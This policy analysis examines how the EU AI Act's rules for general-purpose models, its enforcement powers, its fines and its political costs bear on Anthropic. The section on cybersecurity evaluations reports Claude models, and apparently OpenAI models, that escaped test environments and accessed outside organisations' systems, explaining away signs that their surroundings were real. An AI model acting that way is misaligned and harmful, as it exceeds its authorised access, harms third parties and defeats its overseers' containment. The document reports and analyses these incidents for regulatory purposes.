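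The Commission's reading goes further, applying the duties from the first day of the main training run whether or not a release follows. The notification rule gives this some support, since it would be odd to require notice of a model that has yet to reach the threshold if nothing in the Act applied before release. But notifying the Commission is a much lighter duty than mitigating risks, and Article 2(8) states plainly that the Act does not apply to development before release. Article 55 does mention development, but this doesn't require the Commission's reading, since a company can keep developing a model after putting it on sale.

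The postponement reading is probably the better one. It leaves a gap for a company that trains a dangerous model and never sells it.

### Internal use as a route onto the market

Anthropic could train a model and keep it for its own staff. The AI Act has no provision that expressly covers such internal use, so anyone who wants to apply the Act to it has to argue from other parts of the text. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally.

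The most persuasive version of Pistillo's argument depends on the difference between an AI model and an AI system. A model becomes a system when a developer adds other components, such as an interface, tools and access to computers. The Act applies to models only once they are on the market, but it applies to systems as soon as a company puts them into service, which can include supplying them "for own use in the Union". A company will nearly always have to build a model into a system to get useful research out of it. Under Recital 97, if a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Giving European staff an in-house research agent could therefore bring the agent's underlying model under the Act.

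Pistillo adds that any other result would be strange, because the Act would then cover weaker systems that a company uses internally but leave out those with the most capable models, which are the most likely to pose systemic risks.

But Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, the Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo cites this example without the condition about products and rights, but much of the dispute depends on that condition.

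A model that screens customers' requests for Anthropic is plausibly essential to a service. A model that designs the next Claude is a harder case, because Anthropic could argue that its current products would keep running without it. That argument would be weaker if the model had replaced the company's research staff, since Anthropic would then depend on it for every future product.

The recital then states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that the exception for internal use does not cover these models, which are the ones at issue here, or only that they remain subject to obligations that would apply anyway. Under either reading, a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

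A more practical obstacle is that Anthropic could restrict a research model to staff outside Europe. Pistillo considers whether the Act might still apply if the company shared the model's research output with European colleagues, since Article 2(1) covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. But that provision concerns systems, while Article 55 places duties on providers of models. Pistillo also notes that the meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear, and concludes that whether the Act applies to internal use is an open question.

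Companies use most models internally for only a short time before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and METR estimated in May 2026 that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. Release brings a model under the Act, so the gap in coverage matters most for a model that a company withholds, such as the one Anthropic called Model 2 in its August Risk Report. Measure 4.2 lists keeping a model off the market as a remedy for unacceptable risk, but a company that does so may take the model outside the Act while continuing to use it.

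### Claude models that reached real systems during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic began investigating after OpenAI reported a similar incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

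Three incidents were disclosed in July, the earliest dating from April, and by September Anthropic had found a fourth. Its full assessment covers all four, across seven test runs. They involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and later Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a general-purpose research model that Anthropic uses internally. Press counts vary, partly because many reports rely on the July disclosure.

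The count of four excludes an incident involving Mythos 5 that the British government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access in that test. In Anthropic's four cases, the company had told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open.

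The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, which is normal when testers want to measure a model's full abilities. Testers then rely on containment to prevent harm, and in these tests it failed. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September it revised this view, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal their actions and no goals beyond the assigned task. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

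The incidents are a hard case for the AI Act because they harmed outsiders during an activity that Article 2(8) appears to exempt. They also happened during the kind of adversarial testing that Article 55 requires.

### The Commission's inquiry

In a statement on 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission named loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks the rules address (Fortune, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman on 26 August as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The requests concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models.

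Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed this round of requests in an interview, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not send requests to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. It did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether Anthropic received one in August.

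By mid-October, Anthropic and OpenAI had both received requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. This matches the approach in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which calls informal technical dialogue the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where it is not enough.

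Virkkunen did not publicly name the companies, but she told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered, among other things, whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, she said they also covered external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office was therefore already asking about containment during testing, despite the doubts over whether the Act covers it.

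On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials had "only sent requests for information" and were assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings or accused Anthropic of a breach.

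### The lawyers' disagreement

The lawyers who doubt the Commission's case rely on the research exemption in Article 2(8), which names "testing". The incidents happened while the companies were testing their models.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, any breach would be Anthropic's failure to consider, before testing how well models without their usual safeguards could attack computer systems, what would happen if they could reach real targets. In July, Anthropic conceded that it could have prevented the incidents, or at least made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran.

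Describing the failure as one of planning is not enough to avoid the exemption. Planning a test safely is part of testing, and if the Act does not apply to the test, it is hard to see why it would apply to the planning. The Commission would have to rely on its own view that the duties begin with the main training run, or show a connection to a model on the market.

The exception for real-world testing probably does not apply. The Act defines such testing as trials that a company deliberately holds outside the laboratory, and Anthropic intended its tests as simulations, even though the models acted on real systems. The British institute's test comes closer to the definition because the internet access was intentional, but the institute is a government body and was not trying out a product.

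A better argument starts from the purpose of the exemption. Under REACH, scientific research must take place in controlled conditions, which the EU's chemicals agency takes to mean having procedures that limit the exposure of people and the environment. Pistillo suggests that this control may be one reason the law regulates such research more lightly. A cybersecurity test is not controlled in that sense if it has an open internet connection that nobody has noticed. But REACH is a different law, and Article 2(8) does not make its exemption conditional on good containment. A court might reasonably leave it to the EU's legislators to add such a condition.

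Another reason for caution is that companies may test less often or less realistically if they risk a penalty whenever a test goes wrong, which would make dangerous abilities harder to find before release. The Commission could reduce this risk by focusing on basic precautions, such as checking that the test environment is isolated, rather than on mistakes that a careful tester could not have foreseen.

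### Whether it matters that some models were on sale

Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before a model goes on the market, so it matters whether each model was already on the market when it was tested. Anthropic says all four incidents occurred in evaluations it regularly runs before release. The January case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic did not release until February. On timing alone, Anthropic therefore seems to have a good defence.

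The Commission's broad notion of a model could weaken that defence. Under the guidelines, different stages of development from one pre-training run count as the same model. If Anthropic tested a new version that shared its pre-training run with a Claude model already on sale, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market and that the exemption no longer applied. Outsiders generally cannot tell which Claude models share a run, but the AI Office can ask Anthropic. A court might find this reading too broad, because it would leave Article 2(8) with little to protect except models from a fresh pre-training run.

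The Commission can act more easily on models that Anthropic later sold in Europe, because it would not have to prove that the test itself broke the law. The duties in Article 55 applied to a model once it was on sale there, and the incident during testing was evidence about how the model might behave. Officials could ask whether the risk assessment behind the release was good enough, and whether Anthropic updated it promptly when the incident came to light.

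Anthropic discovered the first three incidents in July 2026 and the fourth in August, so it could not have considered them in earlier decisions. The Commission would still have to argue that a competent assessment would have found them sooner. Anthropic has given that argument some support by acknowledging that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

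The internal research model would test the exemption more directly. Anthropic says the model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, but if Anthropic never placed it on the market, the Commission would have no release decision to examine and could not rely on a later sale. It would have to show that the Act applies to a model during research inside the company.

Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission had asked whether the incidents affected any organisations based in the EU. A European victim would make it easier to argue that the matter concerns systemic risk at EU level, but would not resolve the dispute over Article 2(8), which contains no exception for tests that cause harm in Europe.

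All four incidents happened during the year when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them, so Anthropic could also dispute whether the Commission may penalise that conduct.

### What follows for training, internal use and release

European law is unlikely to stop Anthropic from training a model when a safeguard is missing. The company must notify the Commission of a large training run, and the Commission believes that the duties to assess and mitigate risk apply from the first day of that run. But Article 2(8) gives Anthropic a strong defence while the model is in development. This limitation is serious when the missing safeguard is security against theft, because a thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. The law has more force over further training of a model already on the European market. For a new model, it mainly discourages shortcuts that Anthropic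 would have to defend at release. The same applies to testing, unless the current inquiry leads to a decision that the courts uphold.

It is unclear whether the Act covers *internal use*. Anthropic could not safely ignore the Act, but it could probably arrange its work to reduce the risk. The case for coverage is reasonable if European staff use the model as part of a research system that Anthropic depends on to provide its products, but weak if the company keeps the model outside Europe and does not sell it. A model that automates AI research could still be very valuable under those restrictions, which leaves a large gap in European law as a way to enforce a pause.

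All the duties clearly apply when Anthropic releases a model in the EU, and it must be able to justify its safeguards. Anthropic could avoid this by releasing the model only in other countries, but it would have to clearly and unequivocally rule out European use. Otherwise, under the Commission's guidelines, if another company built the model into a product sold in the EU, the model would count as placed on the EU market and Anthropic would be responsible as its provider.

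## What the AI Office can do and what a breach would cost

Once a Claude model is on sale in the EU, the Commission can demand documents, examine the model, order changes, bar it from the market and fine Anthropic. Losing European sales would probably cost the company more than a fine. On plausible assumptions, either would cost less than holding back a major new model worldwide for six months.

### The steps from monitoring to a ban

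Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it entrusts this work to the AI Office, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. A national regulator cannot fine Anthropic for breaching Article 55, but it can ask the Commission to step in.

The Office does not have to take the steps in order. It can take some from the start, but must meet certain conditions before taking others.

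| Power | What it allows | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | Check compliance with the Act and adherence to the Code | Nothing |
| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel warns the Office about a model | A reasoned alert backed by a majority of the panel |
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Nothing |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself | Consultation of the AI Board and, if the aim is to check compliance, a finding that the information supplied is insufficient |
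| Order to mitigate (Article 93) | Require new safeguards | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | Take the model off the EU market wholly or partly | No specific step, but the order must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings and a chance for the company to reply |

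The scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. According to the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

Companies that build Claude into their own products can also complain. The Commission opened a complaints channel for downstream providers on 31 July 2026 and has a separate one for whistleblowers. An employee who knew that Anthropic had released a model without a safeguard its Framework required could tell the Office directly.

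An information request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for misleading answers. The Office sent Anthropic such a request in the autumn of 2026. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without first finding the company's information insufficient. An alert from the panel is one reason to do so, but the article's wording does not require one.

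The Commission's procedural rules of 20 July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), set out what an evaluation may involve. Officials may ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can request every level of access that Anthropic's own employees have, and make the company switch off logging that would show what they did. With that access, the Office could test a safeguard it doubts without having to rely on Anthropic's Model Report.

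Under Article 93, the Commission seems to need an evaluation before it can order Anthropic to add a missing safeguard. The article lets the Commission ask a provider to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and authorised representatives, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission could restrict sales of the model without an evaluation, but that is the harsher measure, and officials would struggle to show that it was necessary if they had not examined the model.

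None of the measures in Article 93 mentions training. The Commission might argue that a halt to training counts as risk mitigation, but Anthropic would rely on the research exemption.

The procedure may also end without a halt. If Anthropic offers during talks with the AI Office to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. Anthropic might, for example, promise to reach a certain level of security within a year while it continued to sell the model. That promise would be firmer than anything in its RSP, since the Commission could reopen the case if Anthropic broke it, but it would not require Anthropic to pause.

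### Emergency bans

The Commission's fastest power comes from the procedural rules of July 2026, not the Act. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

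When a provider has not met a safeguard, an interim order is more suitable than a fine because it could take effect before a dangerous model had spread. The Commission also would not have to prove intent or negligence at that stage.

Anthropic could challenge the legal basis of such an order. The Act authorises the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and procedural safeguards for cases that may lead to fines. A power to ban a model provisionally is arguably more than a procedural detail. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the new rule only governs how it does so in an emergency. The question seems unsettled enough that a cautious Commission would use the power only against a clear danger.

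### The company's rights and the length of a case

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights set out in the EU's general law on product surveillance. RGPD's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* summarises them as rights to be informed, to be heard and to challenge decisions. Under that law, a company normally has at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect, but in urgent cases authorities can act first and hear the company afterwards.

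The procedure for a fine is slower. The Commission must first send Anthropic its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Anthropic receives the documents that the findings mention, edited to protect other companies' secrets. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file but may not share it with Anthropic. If the Commission imposes a fine, Anthropic can challenge it in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

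Comparable cases have taken much longer than these minimum periods. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and fined it €120 million two years later. Under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, it opened cases against Apple and Meta in March 2024 and fined them 13 months later. Christoph points out that none of the early cases under the Digital Services Act led to a fine within a year.

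Anthropic releases new Claude models quickly. If a case took one or two years, the company would probably have replaced the model several times before the Commission fined it for a missing safeguard, and might have built the safeguard too.

The Commission could still fine Anthropic years after a breach. It has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the breach if the breach was continuing. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the matter spends in court.

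### How the Commission sets a fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, giving deficient information, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a measure it has requested. The maximum fine is the same for all four. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for failures to supply information or access, but the article contains no such limit. The €15 million alternative matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, a threshold Anthropic passed long ago.

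The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Anthropic would have a good defence if it had made a careful assessment that turned out to be wrong, but a much weaker one if it had released a model without a safeguard that its own Framework required. The Code requires a record of departures, which would make it hard for Anthropic to claim that it had not known what it was doing.

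When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and whether the amount is proportionate. It must also take into account the commitments a company has made under the Code. The article does not specify whether these should raise or lower the fine. The natural reading is that they can do either, since a signatory deserves some credit for following the Code in good faith and makes a breach worse by knowingly breaking its commitments.

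The Commission has imposed fines far below the legal maximum in some comparable cases. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, roughly 0.15% of each company's annual turnover, when the law allowed up to 10%. But it may be getting harsher. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, mentions billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in a single week of July 2026.

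### Whether a fine would outweigh the cost of delay

A maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days' worth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, citing the company's filing for a public share offering. If the second half brings in the same amount, revenue for the year will be about $32.6 billion and the maximum fine about $0.98 billion. Both figures are likely to be higher because Anthropic has been growing.

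Anthropic could afford the maximum fine, which would take less than 1% of its money on hand. The company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing.

The cost of delaying a model is harder to estimate. Anthropic would keep selling its existing models, but it would lose the extra sales the new model would have brought and any customers who moved to a competitor. The table shows the cost if these losses come to 10%, 25% or 50% of worldwide revenue for as long as the delay lasts, calculated at the revenue rate of the first half of 2026.

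| Share of revenue lost | One month | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 billion | $0.81 billion | $1.63 billion |
| 25% | $0.68 billion | $2.04 billion | $4.07 billion |
| 50% | $1.36 billion | $4.07 billion | $8.14 billion |

If Anthropic were certain to receive the maximum fine of $0.98 billion, a one-month delay would cost it less than the fine in the first two rows, and a three-month delay would cost less only in the first row. In every other case, it would save money by releasing the model and paying the fine.

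The total revenue drops out of the comparison, because both the fine and the loss are proportional to it. A fine outweighs a delay only if:

*chance of the fine × size of the fine in days of turnover > share of revenue lost × length of the delay in days*

If the maximum fine is certain and a delay cuts revenue by 25%, the longest delay worth accepting is 44 days (10.95 ÷ 0.25). This falls to 22 days if the chance of a fine is one in two, and to about four days if it is one in ten. At the 0.15% of turnover that Apple and Meta paid, even a certain fine would justify a delay of only about two days.

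Several adjustments would make the fine look larger relative to the cost of a delay. One is that Anthropic would offset some of its lost revenue by spending less on serving customers. If it saved half of each lost dollar, a delay would cost half as much as the table shows. The saving may well be smaller, though, because Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and it must pay for much of that capacity whether or not it has a new model to run.

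Anthropic's growth would also help the Commission by raising the maximum fine. Article 101 refers to turnover in the "preceding financial year", which most naturally means the year before the decision. If Anthropic's revenue doubled in 2027 and the Commission fined it in 2028, the maximum would be about $1.95 billion, or 22 days of revenue at the 2026 rate.

The Commission could also fine Anthropic more than once, though not twice for the same conduct. It could treat a breach that continued after the first decision as a new one, and refusing a requested measure is a separate ground for a fine. Three maximum fines would equal 33 days of turnover, and avoiding them would justify delaying a new model by about four months if the model accounted for 25% of revenue. But each fine would require a new decision. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, the daily charges regulators use to force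 a company to comply, but it sets no rate for them and does not clearly give the Commission the power to impose them.

If the Commission managed to impose the maximum fine every year, the fines would amount to a 3% levy on Anthropic's worldwide turnover. Anthropic would still gain by keeping a model on the market if the model added more than the fine to its revenue.

The calculation leaves out how a delay would affect Anthropic's position in the race to build more capable models. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If Anthropic believes this, it will regard a pause in training or internal use as far more damaging than the loss of a few months of sales.

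The threat of a fine could therefore persuade Anthropic to spend a few more weeks on a filter against misuse or an outside evaluation. It is unlikely to make the company wait for protection against state-backed thieves, which could take much longer to build.

### What Anthropic could lose in Europe

An order barring Claude from the EU would reduce Anthropic's revenue while it lasted. In November 2025 the company announced offices in Paris and Munich, in addition to those in Dublin, London and Zurich, and described Europe, the Middle East and Africa as its fastest-growing region. An EU order would not directly affect sales in Britain or Switzerland, which are outside the EU.

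If the EU supplies 15% of Anthropic's revenue, which is an assumption and not a reported figure, an order against every Claude model would cost as much as the maximum fine after 73 days (10.95 ÷ 0.15) and about $4.9 billion over a full year. Matching the fine would take 110 days at a 10% share and 55 days at 20%.

But the Commission would have little reason to bar every Claude model. If one new model lacked a safeguard, a proportionate order would cover that model and leave the older ones on sale. The next table compares Anthropic's options and the possible sanctions over six months, assuming that the EU accounts for 15% of revenue and the new model for 25%.

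| Choice or sanction | Cost to Anthropic over six months |
|---|---|
| Anthropic holds the new model back worldwide | $4.07 billion |
| Anthropic sells the new model everywhere except the EU, by choice or under an order | $0.61 billion |
| The Commission imposes one maximum fine | $0.98 billion |
| The Commission bars every Claude model from the EU | $2.44 billion |

On these assumptions, keeping the model out of Europe costs less than a sixth as much as a worldwide delay, and less than the maximum fine even if that fine were certain to be imposed. A strict AI Office could therefore give Anthropic good reason to withhold a model from Europe but no reason to pause.

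Even a maximum fine combined with a six-month ban on all Claude models would cost $3.42 billion, less than the worldwide delay would. This result would be reversed if the EU supplied more than 19% of Anthropic's revenue, or if the new model were worth less to the company than assumed here. The estimate excludes losses from customers who might leave for good after a ban, so it probably understates the damage.

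### Selling the model elsewhere

AI companies have often launched products in the EU late or not at all. Anthropic opened its Claude website to users in Britain and the United States in July 2023 but not in the EU until May 2024. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU about three months later. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment.

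These decisions predate the Act's duties for general-purpose models, and most were more likely caused by European privacy law than by any rule on catastrophic risk. But they show that companies can treat regions differently and continue developing. A regulator can also force them to do so. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, restored it after adding privacy notices and age checks, and kept selling it in other countries throughout.

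Anthropic could also offer a model only to selected European users. Pisonero Hernández writes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic has offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Restricting a model to vetted users would probably not exempt Anthropic from the Act, which counts a model as available on the market if a company supplies it in the course of business, even for free.

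Leaving Europe out could cost Anthropic much more than the EU's share of revenue suggests, because it could also lose customers elsewhere. A multinational may not want to buy a model that its staff in Munich cannot use, and a software company that sells worldwide may prefer to build on a model with no regional limits. If these losses were large enough, Anthropic might find it cheaper to apply European safeguards everywhere. Companies have done the same under other EU rules, such as those on chemicals and privacy, because many prefer to make one version of a product.

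The same logic applies less well to a pause. A company can adopt a European standard worldwide and still have a product to sell, but if it pauses everywhere until a missing safeguard is ready, it gives up sales in every market. The longer the safeguard takes to build, the stronger the case for selling the model outside the EU in the meantime.

Withholding a model from Europe would also do little to protect Europeans from the worst risks. Someone in another country could use Claude to help make a biological weapon, and the disease could spread to Europe. The model could still be stolen, and Anthropic could use revenue from other markets to train a more capable successor.

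### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and for 200 people in all to implement the Act. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's text, they also recommended paying technical experts far more than usual, hiring them faster and setting up a unit to follow developments at the frontier.

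The Office has grown but is still well short of those numbers. In early 2025 Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, only around 30 of whom were working on the Act. Britain's equivalent institute, which had no law to enforce, had more than 150 staff at the time. In 2026 Virkkunen told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit.

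Other counts are similar. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people across the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. If the Commission fills them all, the two units will have about 110 people, only slightly more than the number the chairs wanted for the safety unit alone.

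The staff appear well qualified. Virkkunen said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names recruits from Oxford University, Google and the British institute, although at that time the Office had no lead scientific adviser and the safety unit had no head. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. It can also hire independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but Christoph warns that few people outside the companies are qualified to do so.

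### The case that a small office still deters

The AI Office's safety unit has 40 people, and the Code's chairs expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only 5 to 15 providers. That is roughly three to eight officials per provider.

The companies also gather most of the evidence, and they risk a fine if they give misleading answers to a formal request. Officials can start with the weakest part of a Model Report rather than assess the whole model from scratch. Whistleblowers, Anthropic's customers and the scientific panel may tell them where to look.

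Regulators can influence companies well before they impose a fine. Christoph argues that online platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and opening cases, even though it fined nobody in the first year. Anthropic has another reason to avoid proceedings while it is trying to sell shares to the public, because it must warn investors about legal risks. Releasing a model in 2026 could still lead to a fine in 2031, when the Office may have more staff and better tests.

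### The case that it does not

Those who doubt the AI Office's strength can point to its first months. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Voss, an ally of the Commission's president, called enforcement of the Act "not on the level" he would like. It also summarises a *New York Times* investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. The Commission's leaders were also undecided about regulating more firmly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

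The Office's workload is growing along with its staff. The July 2026 amendment to the Act made the Office responsible for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Christoph cites a recent estimate by the think tank Pour Demain that supervising general-purpose models will require at least 160 people by 2030.

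Anthropic's knowledge of its own models is a more lasting advantage. Even METR could not settle whether Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed an early warning threshold. The AI Office would face the same uncertainty, and would have to defend its conclusion in court against a company that could afford many experts. Officials would be sensible to choose cases they could easily prove, such as a missed deadline or an undisclosed incident, over a dispute about whether a safeguard was good enough.

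The Office probably does deter Anthropic from hiding information, ignoring the Code's procedures or releasing a model that its own documents describe as unacceptably dangerous. In these cases the evidence would be clear and the company could avoid the risk without giving up much. The Office is much less likely to deter a release that Anthropic can defend with a plausible argument.

Hiring more people would make the Office more likely to notice a weak argument and win the case, but it would not change the maximum fine. Even if the Office caught every breach, it could fine Anthropic at most about 11 days' turnover each time. To threaten a larger loss, it would have to be willing to close the European market to the model, which Anthropic could still sell everywhere else.

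## The political and diplomatic costs of defying the rules

Anthropic sells to governments, lets them test its models and tries to persuade them to regulate AI. Breaching the AI Act could damage all of these relationships. For a company, a *diplomatic cost* is a loss of standing, access or cooperation with governments, separate from any fine or harm to its public reputation.

Nobody can reliably estimate how much political and diplomatic damage Anthropic would suffer by defying the rules. Anthropic has increased the potential damage by publicly asking for strict rules. European governments' need for American technology and fear of American tariffs reduce it by giving them reasons to avoid a confrontation.

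### How a breach would become a diplomatic problem

If Anthropic released a Claude model without a safeguard that its Framework required, at first only the AI Office might know. The Model Report could give officials much of the evidence, and they would have to keep it confidential. The release would damage Anthropic's working relationship with the Office. Officials might send formal demands instead of asking informally, and give the company's views less weight when they next reviewed the Code. Anthropic evidently values having a say, since it promised to work with the Office on keeping the Code up to date with the technology when it announced its signature.

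A formal case would draw other governments into the dispute. Before the AI Office evaluates a model, it must consult the AI Board, on which all 27 member states sit. These governments would not necessarily side with the Commission. France, Germany and Ireland host Anthropic offices and might prefer a quiet settlement. Others might hesitate to let their ministries depend on a supplier that had broken a commitment to a regulator.

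A public decision against Anthropic could lead regulators elsewhere to investigate it too. They would not see the confidential documents, but they would know from the decision what to examine. California, for example, could compare the findings with the framework Anthropic publishes under state law.

All this could happen long before a fine. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission may open proceedings over the 2026 test incidents in December or January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats also take control of both houses of the US Congress in January. Anthropic hopes they will legislate. An open case would not prove a breach, but it would be awkward for Anthropic while it was asking Congress to regulate its industry.

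The political and diplomatic damage also depends on whether a breach looks like defiance. If Anthropic and the Commission disagreed in good faith about the research exemption, most governments would probably see an ordinary legal dispute. Anthropic would lose far more standing if it did something it had told governments no company should be free to do.

### What Anthropic has asked governments to do

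Anthropic's praise for the Code in July 2025 committed it to little beyond signing, but its requests in 2026 went much further. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that officials need the power to "block or deter" the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, but that their powers should not be overly broad. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up.

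Amodei published a sequel on 30 November with five principles for legislation, which Stanton summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models. The government could block releases, training runs and internal use that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public".
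- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic's chief executive has called for the US government to have the power to block training, a power the EU does not clearly have. If the EU ordered Anthropic to halt a training run and the company invoked the research exemption, it would be resisting a power that its own chief executive had requested for the US government.

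Anthropic could reasonably reply that a company can campaign for a new law and still insist that officials apply the existing one as written. Amodei also wants any power to block models to follow a well-defined process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A court would probably accept the distinction between proposed and existing law, but politicians might find it less convincing if a Claude model had just caused harm.

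The proposals are not a promise to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a much stricter condition than one missing safeguard.

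Anthropic has nevertheless accepted some delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable.

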